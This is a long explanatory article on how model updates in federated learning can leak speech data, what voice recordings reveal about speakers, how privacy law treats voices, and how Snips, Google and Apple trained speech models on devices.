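# Privacy of Speech Data in Federated Learning: What Shared Gradients Reveal, and How Audio Differs from Images

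## How federated learning handles a recording

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends the current model to a group of phones or smart speakers. Each device, called a client, trains the model a little on its own data and sends back a model update, a list of numbers that specify how the model should change. The server averages the updates into a new model and begins the next round. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016, and both Google and Apple have since used it for keyboards and voice assistants.

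The main attraction of federated learning was privacy. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed that each client keep its training data and send the server only an update, which the server could discard after using it. They argued from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, that an update can never reveal more than the raw data it was computed from, and they expected it to reveal much less.

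*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) acknowledges that users still have to trust the server to some degree, and a footnote describes a case in which the update reveals what a user typed. Suppose a model has one weight for every word in its vocabulary, and a phone computes a gradient (roughly, the direction in which each weight should move) from everything its owner has typed. The non-zero entries are then exactly the words the owner used. The footnote adds that a dense neural network would be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the basic scheme comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

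Federated learning's promise of privacy is harder to keep for speech than for most data, because a recording carries the speaker's voice as well as the words. Since 2021, researchers have recovered speakers' identities, their words and sometimes the audio itself from model updates, mostly in laboratory settings that favour the attacker. The significance of these results depends on how the device processes a recording before it sends anything.

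### From sound to a grid of numbers

*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2023) uses a keyword-spotting model, which detects a short fixed word or command, here one of ten such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Each utterance (one continuous stretch of recorded speech) lasts one second and is sampled 16,000 times, so its waveform is a list of 16,000 numbers.

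Software on the device first boosts the high frequencies a little, by subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. It then cuts the waveform into frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and starts a new frame every 512 samples, so each frame shares three quarters of its samples with the next. With some padding at the ends, 32 frames cover the second. (These are long frames. Speech recognisers more often use about 25 milliseconds.)

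A Fourier transform then splits each frame into frequencies and gives each one a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle when the frame begins). The software keeps the magnitude and discards the phase. It also pools neighbouring frequencies into 32 bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones to match human hearing, since most people easily tell 200 hertz from 300 but struggle to tell 7,000 from 7,100. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with 32 time steps and 32 bands. It has 1,024 values, about a sixteenth as many as the waveform.

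Some systems compress further, into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). They take the logarithm of the band energies in each frame and apply a cosine transform, so that a few coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum. Li and colleagues also tested this version, starting from 128 bands and keeping 32 coefficients per frame, which they shifted and scaled to a standard mean and variance. The grid again has 32 values per frame, but each now describes the frame's whole spectrum instead of one band.

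This speech model never receives the waveform, so even a perfect attack on it recovers only the grid, which lacks the phase and any detail finer than a band. The attacker has to fill in that missing information to reconstruct the recording. An image model usually takes in the pixels themselves, so a perfect attack on it yields the picture.

The missing detail is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025), a paper on simulating cochlear implants, describes the standard remedy for missing phase, the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts from a guess at the phase and keeps adjusting it until the spectrogram matches one that a real waveform could produce. This works because neighbouring frames share samples, so the magnitudes in one constrain the phase in the next. Mel-spectrograms lose more than phase, and *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram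 Predictions* (2017) calls their inversion "a challenging inverse problem", but it produces high-quality speech from them with a neural network. The missing detail reduces the sound quality an attacker can recover, by an amount that depends on how fine the grid is, but nobody should count on it as protection.

### From the grid to a gradient

The keyword model slides small filters over the grid to pick up local patterns, condenses the results, and ends in ten outputs, one per command. Its layers have about 1.6 million weights in total, the numbers that training changes. To train on a recording, the device runs the grid through the model and compares the output with the correct label to get a single number, the loss. The most common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct word. If that word is "yes", the loss is about 1.6 when the model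 gave it a probability of 0.2 and about 0.1 when the model gave it 0.9.

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. One weight is enough to see how it works. Let the model multiply its input x by a weight w, and let the loss be the squared distance from a target t:

loss = (wx − t)²

Take w = 0.5, x = 3 and t = 2. The model outputs 1.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient is

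2x(wx − t) = 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3

The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Training moves the weight a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 0.65, the output becomes 1.95, and the loss drops to 0.0025.

That formula contains the private input x. An onlooker who sees the gradient, −3, and knows w and t can solve 2x(0.5x − 2) = −3 and narrow x to 1 or 3. If the model also has a second weight b, which starts at zero and is added to the output, the gradient for b is 2(wx + b − t) = −1. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x = 3, and the onlooker doesn't need to know the target t to do this.

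Li and colleagues' model produces 1.6 million gradient values from 1,024 inputs, or more than 1,500 values for each unknown input. Attackers therefore think it worthwhile to try to recover the inputs, although success is not guaranteed because many of the values are redundant or zero and a deep network mixes the inputs together. They usually try gradient matching, adjusting a made-up input until its gradient resembles the observed one.

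### One gradient, or the result of many steps

The training method determines what a client sends, and McMahan and colleagues described two such methods. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), each client computes one gradient, averaged over its local data, and sends it to the server. The server averages these gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and uses the result to update the shared model once.

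In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client takes many training steps on its own, then uploads its new weights, or equivalently the total change in them, and the server averages the uploads. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round.

FedAvg exists because uploads are slow. On a handwritten-digit task, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of communication to reach 99% accuracy with FedSGD and only 20 with FedAvg. The gain shrank when most clients held examples of just two digits, with FedSGD needing 483 rounds and FedAvg 229. That setup is closer to real life, where each phone has mostly one person's data.

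FedAvg also incidentally makes attacks harder. As *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes, the server observes the weights it sent, the weights the client returned and the number of local examples, but not the steps in between. In the one-weight model, suppose the client takes a second step on a new example, x = 2 and t = 1. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (1.3 − 1) = 1.2, so the weight falls from 0.65 to 0.59. The server sees only the change from 0.5 to 0.59, which many other pairs of examples could also produce.

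Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, explained why it is hard to recover a client's data from the weights of a full-sized network. The client computes its later gradients at weights the server never sees, it uses many batches in an unknown order, and the labels vary from step to step along with the weights. They got around much of this by simulating the client's whole training run on made-up images and adjusting the images until the run ended at the observed weights. When a client had made ten passes over ten batches of five small pictures of handwritten characters, they recovered over 45% of its images, compared with under 10% for an earlier method.

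FedAvg makes an attack harder without ruling it out, at least for small images and clients with little data. Li and colleagues tested the easiest case for an attacker, a single gradient from a single recording. Dimitrov and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use FedSGD, so success in that setting is best read as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from a deployed system.

### What the speech models output

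Keyword spotting is the smallest of the common speech tasks. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) classes it as a specialised form of speech recognition that has to be accurate with very little computation. A keyword-spotting model outputs a short list of scores, and each training label is one item from a known list.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text and involves larger models, inputs and labels than keyword recognition. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, a paper from Apple and Purdue University, simulated federated training of a model with 250 million weights. Each training example pairs a recording with its transcript. Clients take several local training steps and upload the change in weights. Such a model outputs probabilities for letters or pieces of words at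 each moment of the audio, and software assembles these into a sentence. An attacker's task is harder than with keywords because ten seconds of speech, with the framing that Li and colleagues used, makes a grid of about 10,000 values, and the label is a whole sentence that is itself private.

The standard score for ASR is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the system writes "turn kitchen light off now", it has dropped one word, changed one and added one, so three errors over five words give a WER of 60%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%. Pelikan and colleagues found that the WER of their federated models was at worst 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than that of centrally trained ones. When an attacker reconstructs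 a transcript, a low WER means a greater loss of privacy, because the reconstruction is close to what the speaker said.

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, whatever words are spoken. The model turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. Its designers train it to place recordings of one person close together and recordings of different people far apart. To compare two recordings, the system takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and accepts a match if the result is above some threshold. With only two numbers per embedding, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96 and would probably pass as the same person, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

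Anyone can download a ready-made embedding model, so attackers can use embeddings too. Li and colleagues ran their reconstructed audio through such a model to test whether it still matched the original speaker.

### Who could attack, and what each attacker sees

| Attacker | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Each client's update, the model it sent out, the number of local examples | Nothing; it follows the protocol |
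| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out, and which clients it selects |
| Eavesdropper | Traffic between the server and the clients they can tap, if they can read it | Nothing |
| Another client | Successive versions of the shared model, plus its own data | Its own update |

Most research assumes an honest-but-curious server. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls such attacks passive, meaning the server trains the model as agreed but may use outside knowledge to improve a reconstruction. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) also allows the passive attacker to be an eavesdropper between client and server who knows the model's structure and training method. Such an eavesdropper is as well placed as the server for the clients they can tap, but would first have to get past any encryption on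 the connection.

A malicious server can alter the weights it sends out so that the returning gradients expose more. It could also fill a round with fake clients to isolate one real person's contribution. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that clients can detect the anomalies such tampering leaves, and sets it aside as a separate threat.

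Their own results concern the honest-but-curious server. With modern, performance-tuned image models, they find that reconstruction "appears improbable" even when the update is computed from a single picture. They exclude attackers who have a generative model of the client's kind of data, and they leave open whether the conclusion holds for other kinds of data, including speech.

Another client is the weakest of the four possible attackers. If only two clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, either one can double the new shared model's weights and subtract its own to get the other's. With thousands of participants, the same subtraction gives only the combined weights of all the others. Secure aggregation aims to limit the server in much the same way by showing it only the sum of many updates. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

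Google has begun to change what phones send to its servers. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) conceded that updates in the first generation of systems could expose private information. They proposed a new definition of federated learning that allows raw data to leave the device as long as users control who may process it and how. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the system that followed in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones encrypt and upload the training data itself, and secure hardware on the server decrypts it and runs only programs that Google has published in advance. Google's engineers see neither the data nor anyone's individual gradient.

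Google uses the new system for keyboard models of up to 10 million weights and has reported no speech models on it. The attacks on speech all target the older arrangement, in which gradients or weight changes leave the device. The new system blocks these attacks as long as its hardware is secure. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had advised against sending raw examples to such hardware, because a breach would then expose the examples themselves (for a voice assistant, the recordings) instead of gradients.

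## What a voice recording reveals about a person

A voice assistant's recording contains more than its user meant to send. When someone asks for the weather, the recording also captures their voice, some trace of their mood and background sounds from the room. In the survey *Privacy in Speech Technology*, Bäckström (2023) calls the information the service needs "target information" and everything else "side information". People have much less control over side information than over their words. Bäckström classes body characteristics and current state of health as completely outside a speaker's control, and emotions as only partly controllable.

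Few people know how much a voice recording can reveal about them. For *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022) surveyed 683 people across the UK. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal physical or mental health, and 42.5% had never thought about anyone inferring personal information from speech. Participants were only moderately concerned after watching a short educational video, which the researchers attributed largely to their not knowing how someone could misuse the data.

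### The words and the voice

The words are the easiest part of a recording to recover, and they survive heavy compression. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system from Alibaba's Qwen team that reduces speech to 25 codes per second, each with 32,768 possible values. That is 375 bits per second, against 256,000 for an ordinary waveform with 16,000 samples per second at 16 bits each. When the team transcribed English speech from the codes alone, the word error rate was 3.1% on one standard test set and 7.5% on another. Both sets contain sentences read aloud, so speech recorded in a living room with the television on would give worse results. The team also trained the codes to keep the words, whereas an attacker's blurry reconstruction may lose them. Still, an attacker who wants only the words needs only a small fraction of the data in the recording.

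The sound of the voice takes only a little more data, about 2,200 bits per second in a second Qwen system. The team rebuilt 2,620 utterances from that data, and a speaker-verification model scored the rebuilt voices at 0.95 for similarity to the originals.

People are also good at matching voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 native English speakers in the US and played pairs of clips, averaging about five seconds each, to 304 listeners. When both clips came from the same person, the median listener recognized this every time. When the clips came from two people whose voices software had identified as similar, the median listener mistook them for the same person in 11% of cases.

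Identifying a stranger by voice requires something to compare the voice with, such as a labelled recording from a video or an earlier call. Bäckström gives the example of someone who links a voice on a work-related site to the same voice in an online support group or a dating app. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech, 2025) ranks several features of speech by how much they help identify the speaker. From least to most helpful, they are pitch, linguistic style, the mix of speech sounds and speaker embeddings. Because linguistic style helps, even a transcript without the audio reveals something about who spoke.

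Bäckström and colleagues also point out that a failed identification can leak information. Suppose the true speaker is usually among the ten closest matches in a database of 1,000 people, but is not the closest. The attacker cannot name the speaker but can discard 99% of the candidates.

### Age, sex, accent and occupation

Two recent studies measured how well software can guess a speaker's traits. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the *Vox-Profile* benchmark from more than 15 public collections of English speech. An adapted version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, gave their best results on most traits. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) computed a 192-number speaker embedding from each clip and trained small classifiers on the embeddings. They trained on YouTube recordings of 5,994 celebrities and tested on others.

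| Trait | Feng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues, from one clip | Guessing by group size, same data as the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 99% | 55% |
| Age, in three groups | 70% | 76% | 71% |
| Accent or origin | 93% for 3 broad groups, 76% for 16 narrower ones | 64% for 29 nationalities | 39% |
| Profession, in six groups | Not tested | 53% | 42% |

Software can identify a speaker's sex almost with certainty. Its accuracy on age is less impressive than it looks, because most of the celebrities in the data fall into one age group and guessing is already right 71% of the time. Apart from sex, software improves most over guessing on accent, but the two teams disagree about what to measure. Rahman and colleagues used nationality as a stand-in for accent. Feng and colleagues object that nobody can reliably infer nationality from speech, especially for people who grew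 up with several languages or outside their parents' country. They instead label speakers by the region or language family that shaped their English. That seems the better measure, and for some speakers it comes close to identifying ethnic origin.

The amount of recorded speech affects how accurately a speaker's traits can be inferred. Feng and colleagues excluded clips shorter than three seconds because they considered them too short for reliable estimates, so their figures do not apply to a one-word command. When Rahman and colleagues pooled their predictions over all of a speaker's clips, often hundreds, accuracy rose to 83% for age, 75% for accent and 60% for profession. A phone that records its owner week after week accumulates this kind of collection.

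With 16 accent labels, Whisper reached 76%, while a model designed to recognise speakers reached 42%. OpenAI built Whisper to transcribe speech, but a model that handles many accents apparently develops a good internal representation of them.

A combination of common traits can single someone out. Rahman and colleagues tested this on 72 celebrities by counting how many had a profile of sex, age group, nationality and profession that nobody else in the set shared. Of the 72, 38.9% had a unique profile based on their true traits, and 31.9% did based on traits that software inferred from their recordings. The software's mistakes gave little protection, because the share of people in groups of fewer than five with the same profile rose slightly, from 65.3% with the true traits to 68.1% with the inferred ones.

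These percentages depend heavily on the size of the group. With 1,044 possible profiles and only 72 people, we would expect many people to have a unique profile, but in a country of 50 million almost everyone would share one with thousands of others. The traits harm privacy most when the group is small. In a household of four with one smart speaker, sex and age group may be enough to tell who spoke.

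### Emotion, health and the room

Emotion is much harder to recognise than sex or accent. Feng and colleagues tested their models on podcast clips that human raters had given one of nine labels, such as happy, angry or afraid. They used macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds the true cases of each emotion without raising false alarms. Their best model scored 0.42, where random guessing would get roughly 0.1. A system that came top in a 2025 competition scored 0.43, even though it could use the transcript as well as the sound. The labels may be part of the difficulty, since people often disagree about what a stranger is feeling.

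An unreliable inference about a speaker can still do harm if someone acts on it. The threats in Bäckström's survey include sellers who raise prices when a customer sounds emotional and insurers who raise premiums when a voice shows signs of depression.

Parkinson's disease tends to make speech quieter and flatter, and depression can slow it down and lengthen the pauses. Dysarthria, a weakness or loss of control in the muscles used for speaking, makes it slurred. *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* (Kröger, Lutz and Raschke, 2020) reviews what researchers have inferred from voices, including health, personality, intoxication, sleepiness and socioeconomic status. In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, the best model distinguished fluent speech from speech with interruptions typical of stuttering, such as blocks and repeated sounds, about 81% of the time.

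A health classifier that works in the laboratory would do much worse as a screening tool, because most users are healthy. Suppose it catches 90% of people with a disease, wrongly flags 10% of those without it, and one user in 100 has the disease. Among 10,000 users, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so only one flag in twelve is correct. An insurer might still find the flags worth using, since flagged users are about eight times as likely to be ill as the average user. If it charged them more, eleven in twelve of those charged would not have the disease.

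Williams, Pizzi and colleagues (2023), in *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio*, note that everyday recordings can also contain background speech, clues to location and the acoustics of the room. Bäckström adds the distance to the microphone and the make of the device. The people in the background did not start the recording or accept any terms. Bäckström considers the problem most acute for wake-word detectors, which listen all the time, so users cannot choose when the device processes sound.

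### How much audio a voice clone needs

Modern speech synthesisers can imitate a person from a short sample, so an attacker can do more with a few seconds of recovered audio now than when federated learning began. The Qwen team advertise voice cloning from three seconds of audio. Their system covers ten languages, and anyone may download it and use it commercially. It can copy a voice from a clip and its transcript, which preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation better, or from only a speaker embedding computed from the clip. In principle, an attacker with the right kind of embedding would not need the audio.

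Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a model in November 2026 that clones voices in real time on a laptop or a smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

Cloned voices fool many listeners. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each, using a commercial ElevenLabs service that cost as little as $5 a month. Listeners who heard a real voice and then its clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 people judged whether single clips were real or generated. They identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook a third of the real voices for fakes. Longer clips were easier to judge.

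Criminals and political operatives already use such clones. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150.

The listeners in these experiments did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another listening study, cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, such as a partner or a friend. That leaves open how well the classic fraud would work, in which a relative appears to call in distress. According to *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a sample with little intonation can also produce flat speech even when the new text calls for strong emotion, and requests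 to set a timer are mostly flat. The same work trains models to depend less on the sample's tone, so this limit may not last.

A recovered sentence is long enough to clone a voice if the audio is clean. A one-second command is shorter than the advertised minimum for cloning, but an attacker might join several from the same person. People who post videos of themselves already give cloners better material, so the privacy loss is greatest for people whose voices are not online, including many children.

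### Voices and faces

Much of this applies to photographs too, and they sometimes reveal more than a recording. A face identifies a person at least as readily as a voice does, and it also reveals age and sex. A picture can show a skin condition, a wheelchair, a street sign or the faces of a dozen bystanders, and anyone can see these without special software. Fake faces are also at least as convincing as fake voices. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could not tell generated portraits from real ones better than chance, while listeners in earlier studies spotted cloned voices 70% to 80% of the time. In all these respects, photographs and voice recordings differ only in degree.

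Every utterance has a speaker, whereas many photographs show no person, and a collection of cat pictures or handwritten digits reveals little about anyone's body. Speech also carries language, so the same second of audio contains both what someone said and a biological trace of who said it.

A speaker's voice is hard to separate from the words. Someone can blur a face in a photograph before sharing it, but a voice and its words occupy the same moments and frequencies. Software can replace the voice, with uneven results. Rahman and colleagues ran clips through four standard anonymisation systems, and their sex classifier was still right 80% of the time on the output of one system and 47% on that of another. They had trained the classifier only on ordinary speech, so an attacker who also trained it on anonymised speech would probably do better.

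Finally, a microphone can pick up people in the next room, while a camera records only what is in front of it. Someone can see a camera pointing at them and step aside, but may never know that a phone on a table has recorded their conversation.

### How the law treats a voice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A voice recording usually qualifies. Stricter rules apply to biometric data, which Article 4(14) defines as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that makes it possible to identify them uniquely. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It gives the same protection to data about health and ethnic origin.

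A speaker embedding computed to recognise the speaker is almost certainly biometric data, but a recording stored on a server is not automatically. The law makes the same distinction between facial recognition data and photographs.

The other categories in Article 9 may bring recordings under the strict rules anyway. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019), by lawyers and speech researchers, argues that speech is likely to count as sensitive because it can indicate ethnic origin, among other things. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case about Meta strengthens this argument. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cited the ruling in *Opinion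 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) without applying it to speech. The ruling fits speech well, since accent and words arrive in one signal. If courts applied it to speech, though, almost any voice service would need explicit consent, and regulators have not gone that far.

*Personal information inference from voice recordings* argues that the law should recognise inferences about a person as personal data in their own right. It also questions whether people can give informed consent to uses they have never heard of.

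Illinois has one of the strictest American biometric privacy laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires written consent and lets individuals sue. Its definitions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, cover voiceprints and scans of face geometry and explicitly exclude photographs. They do not mention the voice recordings from which voiceprints can be computed, so whether a company has violated the act depends on what it does with the audio.

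For children under 13, US law protects the recording itself. Since 2013 the federal rule on children's online privacy has counted photographs and audio files of a child as personal information, for which a company needs a parent's consent. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published amendments to this *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that also count biometric identifiers as personal information if software can use them to recognise a person. *Unpacking the FTC's COPPA amendments* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists voiceprints and faceprints among these identifiers. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments.

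A company can still answer a child's spoken question without asking a parent first, if it collects the audio only for that purpose. Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* and Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explain that the company's privacy notice must describe this practice and say that it deletes the audio immediately after responding. The exception clearly does not allow the company to keep the recording and train a model on it. It is less clear whether federated training on a child's tablet, where the audio never reaches the company, counts as collecting the recording.

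### Whether a model update is personal data

If an update is personal data, a company that trains a speech model on people's phones needs a legal basis for receiving it and must protect it accordingly. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* is the most detailed official guidance on a related question, whether a finished AI model is personal data. In it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that models are not always anonymous. A model that a company has fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice is never anonymous, because its purpose is to reproduce information about that person.

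Under the EDPB's test for other models, the chance that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data by querying it. Regulators must assess this case by case, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time needed and the technology available. The opinion also says that information can relate to a person even when only software can decode it, so a company cannot argue that a list of weights is exempt because it means nothing to a human reader.

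An update is harder for the company to defend as anonymous than a finished model, because it comes from one device instead of thousands and the server may know whose device it is. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish regulator discuss updates in *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing that names speech models as one use of the method. They say it is not straightforward, and may be impossible in most cases, to extract information about a person in the training data from the gradients or weights that devices send. They also say that sending updates carries less risk than sending the data. But they warn companies not to assume that updates are anonymous, and they want an assessment at the start of each project. The ICO, the UK regulator, also warns in *Federated learning* that gradients may indirectly expose private training data.

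In the European Union briefing, the legal status of an update depends on how well attacks work, so published attacks on speech models bear directly on what companies may do. A company can run those attacks on its own system and show that they fail, but under the EDPB's opinion this is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. One could argue more strictly that an update is already information derived from an identified person's speech if the server can link it to an account, even if nobody can turn it back into sound.

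## Voice assistants trained on users' own devices

Companies determine much of what a model update can expose by choosing which recordings a device keeps, how much it trains before sending the update, and how the server handles the result. Google and Apple have both described speech systems that they trained on customers' devices, but their descriptions are incomplete. The earliest published test came from a small French company and involved no customers.

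### An early test with "Hey Snips"

Snips, a Paris company that made voice assistants, wanted to detect its wake phrase better without collecting recordings from people's homes. For *Federated Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2018), Leroy, Coucke and colleagues gathered about 70,000 short recordings from 1,774 contributors, who said "Hey Snips" and other short sentences into their own microphones. They then simulated federated learning by treating 1,374 of the contributors as separate devices and training a model of about 190,000 weights across them.

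With plain averaging, the model detected only 67% of wake phrases after 400 rounds, at a setting that allowed five false alarms an hour. Detection rose to 98% when the server applied the updates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

Extra training on each device also helped less than in earlier work on images. Leroy and colleagues suspect this is because voices vary. The simulated users in the image tests all held similar kinds of pictures, but each person says "Hey Snips" with their own pitch and accent, so models trained on different people may differ too much to average well. In the best setting, a device took only 2.4 training steps per round on average. After so few steps, a device's update is close to a single gradient, which helps an attacker.

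A device that joined one round in ten would upload only about 8 MB over 100 rounds. Labeling was a bigger obstacle, since Leroy and colleagues at Snips used software that would not easily fit on a device to mark where each part of the phrase began and ended. They left open how a real smart speaker would label its own audio.

### "Hey Google"

A wake-phrase detector scores incoming sound, and the assistant activates when the score passes a threshold. Accidental activations are valuable training data, but Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2020) explain in *Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning* that Google did not log them centrally, so its engineers had to train on stand-in data. This gave Google a reason to train the detector on users' phones.

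In one simulation of federated training on 1.5 million recordings by 8,000 English speakers, the labels came from a "teacher" model that Google had already trained on hand-labelled audio. The new model learned to match the teacher's scores. It missed 2.1% of wake phrases when trained this way and 1.4% when trained on correct labels, at about the same rate of false alarms.

Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022), in *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, then trained on real phones, in what they believed was the first launch of a federated speech model to users. Owners had to opt in to "save audio recordings on this device and help Google improve speech technologies". Each phone kept an encrypted store of snippets recorded when the Assistant activated or nearly activated. It could add any number of activations but no more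 than 20 near activations a day, and it deleted each snippet after 63 days. In March 2022 the median phone held 175 snippets averaging 1.7 seconds, or about five minutes of audio.

Nobody at Google could listen to these snippets, so the teacher model again supplied the labels. To catch its mistakes, the phone also recorded hints, such as whether a stronger model on the server had accepted the clip and whether the user tried again a few seconds later. In a side study, 117 people played back 11,908 of their own snippets and marked which ones contained the wake phrase. The engineers used the results to decide which combinations of hints to trust, and they discarded the 60% of training data that didn't have a trusted combination.

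Phones trained only while charging, idle and on an unmetered network, and no phone contributed more than once in 24 hours. In each round, 400 phones took up to 640 training steps each, compared with 2.4 at Snips, and uploaded new values for the model's 320,000 weights.

It also gives an attacker much less information about the audio than a laboratory gradient does. The detector receives 40 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, so a 1.7-second snippet holds 6,800 values. If filtering left the median phone with about 70 snippets, it trained on about 476,000 values and sent back changes to 320,000 weights. An attacker would need strong assumptions about what speech looks like to recover all of the audio from so few numbers. An attacker might still recover a few snippets or a trait of the speaker, and laboratory attacks have reconstructed spoken commands from the gradients of keyword models.

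The documented protections are limited. Google's server held updates only in temporary memory and released them only in aggregate. Google also clipped each phone's update, which limits how far one phone can move the model, but Hard and colleagues list clipping as a tuning setting, not a privacy measure. They mention neither added noise nor secure aggregation. Clipping without noise does not provide differential privacy, and without secure aggregation an honest-but-curious server could inspect each phone's weights. Google may have used either protection without reporting it.

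Google then compared models on live phones. Its engineers could not hear whether an activation was accidental, so they inferred this from what the user did next. The filtered federated model cut apparent false activations by 9% to 11% compared with a centrally trained model. A model that combined federated and central training cut them by 19% to 23%, although this test ran a month later and needed an adjustment. The effect on genuine activations was unclear, with estimates for the combined model ranging from a 10% loss to a 4% gain.

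In the combined method, the server gave the centrally trained weights ten times as much influence as the federated ones. The data for central training came from paid vendors, YouTube and Google's own logs. The best "Hey Google" model therefore still depended heavily on audio that Google held.

### Talk that was not meant for the device

Sounds that a detector nearly mistakes for the wake phrase are useful for training, and many of them are private conversation. In Google's listening study, 91% of the snippets that the phone had rejected, and that the user had not followed with another attempt, contained other talk or noise and no wake phrase. The engineers also kept some clips that scored highly as "Hey Google" but that the phone's speaker recognition had rejected. Some of these were presumably the owner's voice, wrongly rejected, and others probably came from relatives, guests or other people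 in the room.

Sounds that accidentally trigger smart speakers are easy to find. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and published more than 1,000 accidental triggers. It also found new ones by searching a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound like the wake phrase.

As of August 2026, Google's help page *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* says the setting is off by default. When it is on, the device may store 20 near activations a day for up to 63 days, possibly without any indication to the user. That allows 1,260 clips, or roughly 36 minutes of audio at the average length in the 2022 study.

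In May 2024, Google described a programme that stored only voice recordings. The device now also keeps a transcript of up to the first 20 words it hears when the Assistant activates or nearly activates, about eight seconds of normal speech. Smart home devices with cameras can also store images to help them detect gestures, gaze and lip movement. The 2024 page told users that Google aggregated the model changes across many people. Google has since removed that sentence, though this may be only an edit to the wording.

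When the Assistant activates, the device may send the recording to Google to answer the request. Audio from a near miss, when the Assistant almost activates, stays on the device, so its contents could reach the server only through the model update. A successful attack on this system would therefore expose the recordings that users are least likely to know about.

A visitor has no setting to change, and a parent who turns the feature on may not realise that it also covers a child talking in the kitchen. But the training also prevents accidental activations, which would otherwise send recordings to a server. Google's live tests suggest that this benefit is real, but the people whose near misses produced it had no say in whether their speech was used.

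### Apple's speaker verification

Apple used federated learning to help its devices recognize whether their owner is saying the wake phrase. In *Improving on-device speaker verification using federated learning with privacy*, Granqvist, Seigel and colleagues (2020) trained a separate classifier on people's devices to predict a personal characteristic of the speaker from the wake phrase. They did not train the verification model itself on the devices. The labels were sensitive details already stored there. Granqvist and colleagues don't disclose what these were, although the earlier studies they cite predicted gender and emotion.

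Apple then ran the finished classifier on 1.7 million centrally stored wake phrases from 18,700 speakers and trained the verification model to predict both the speaker and the characteristic. The work was mainly on Japanese.

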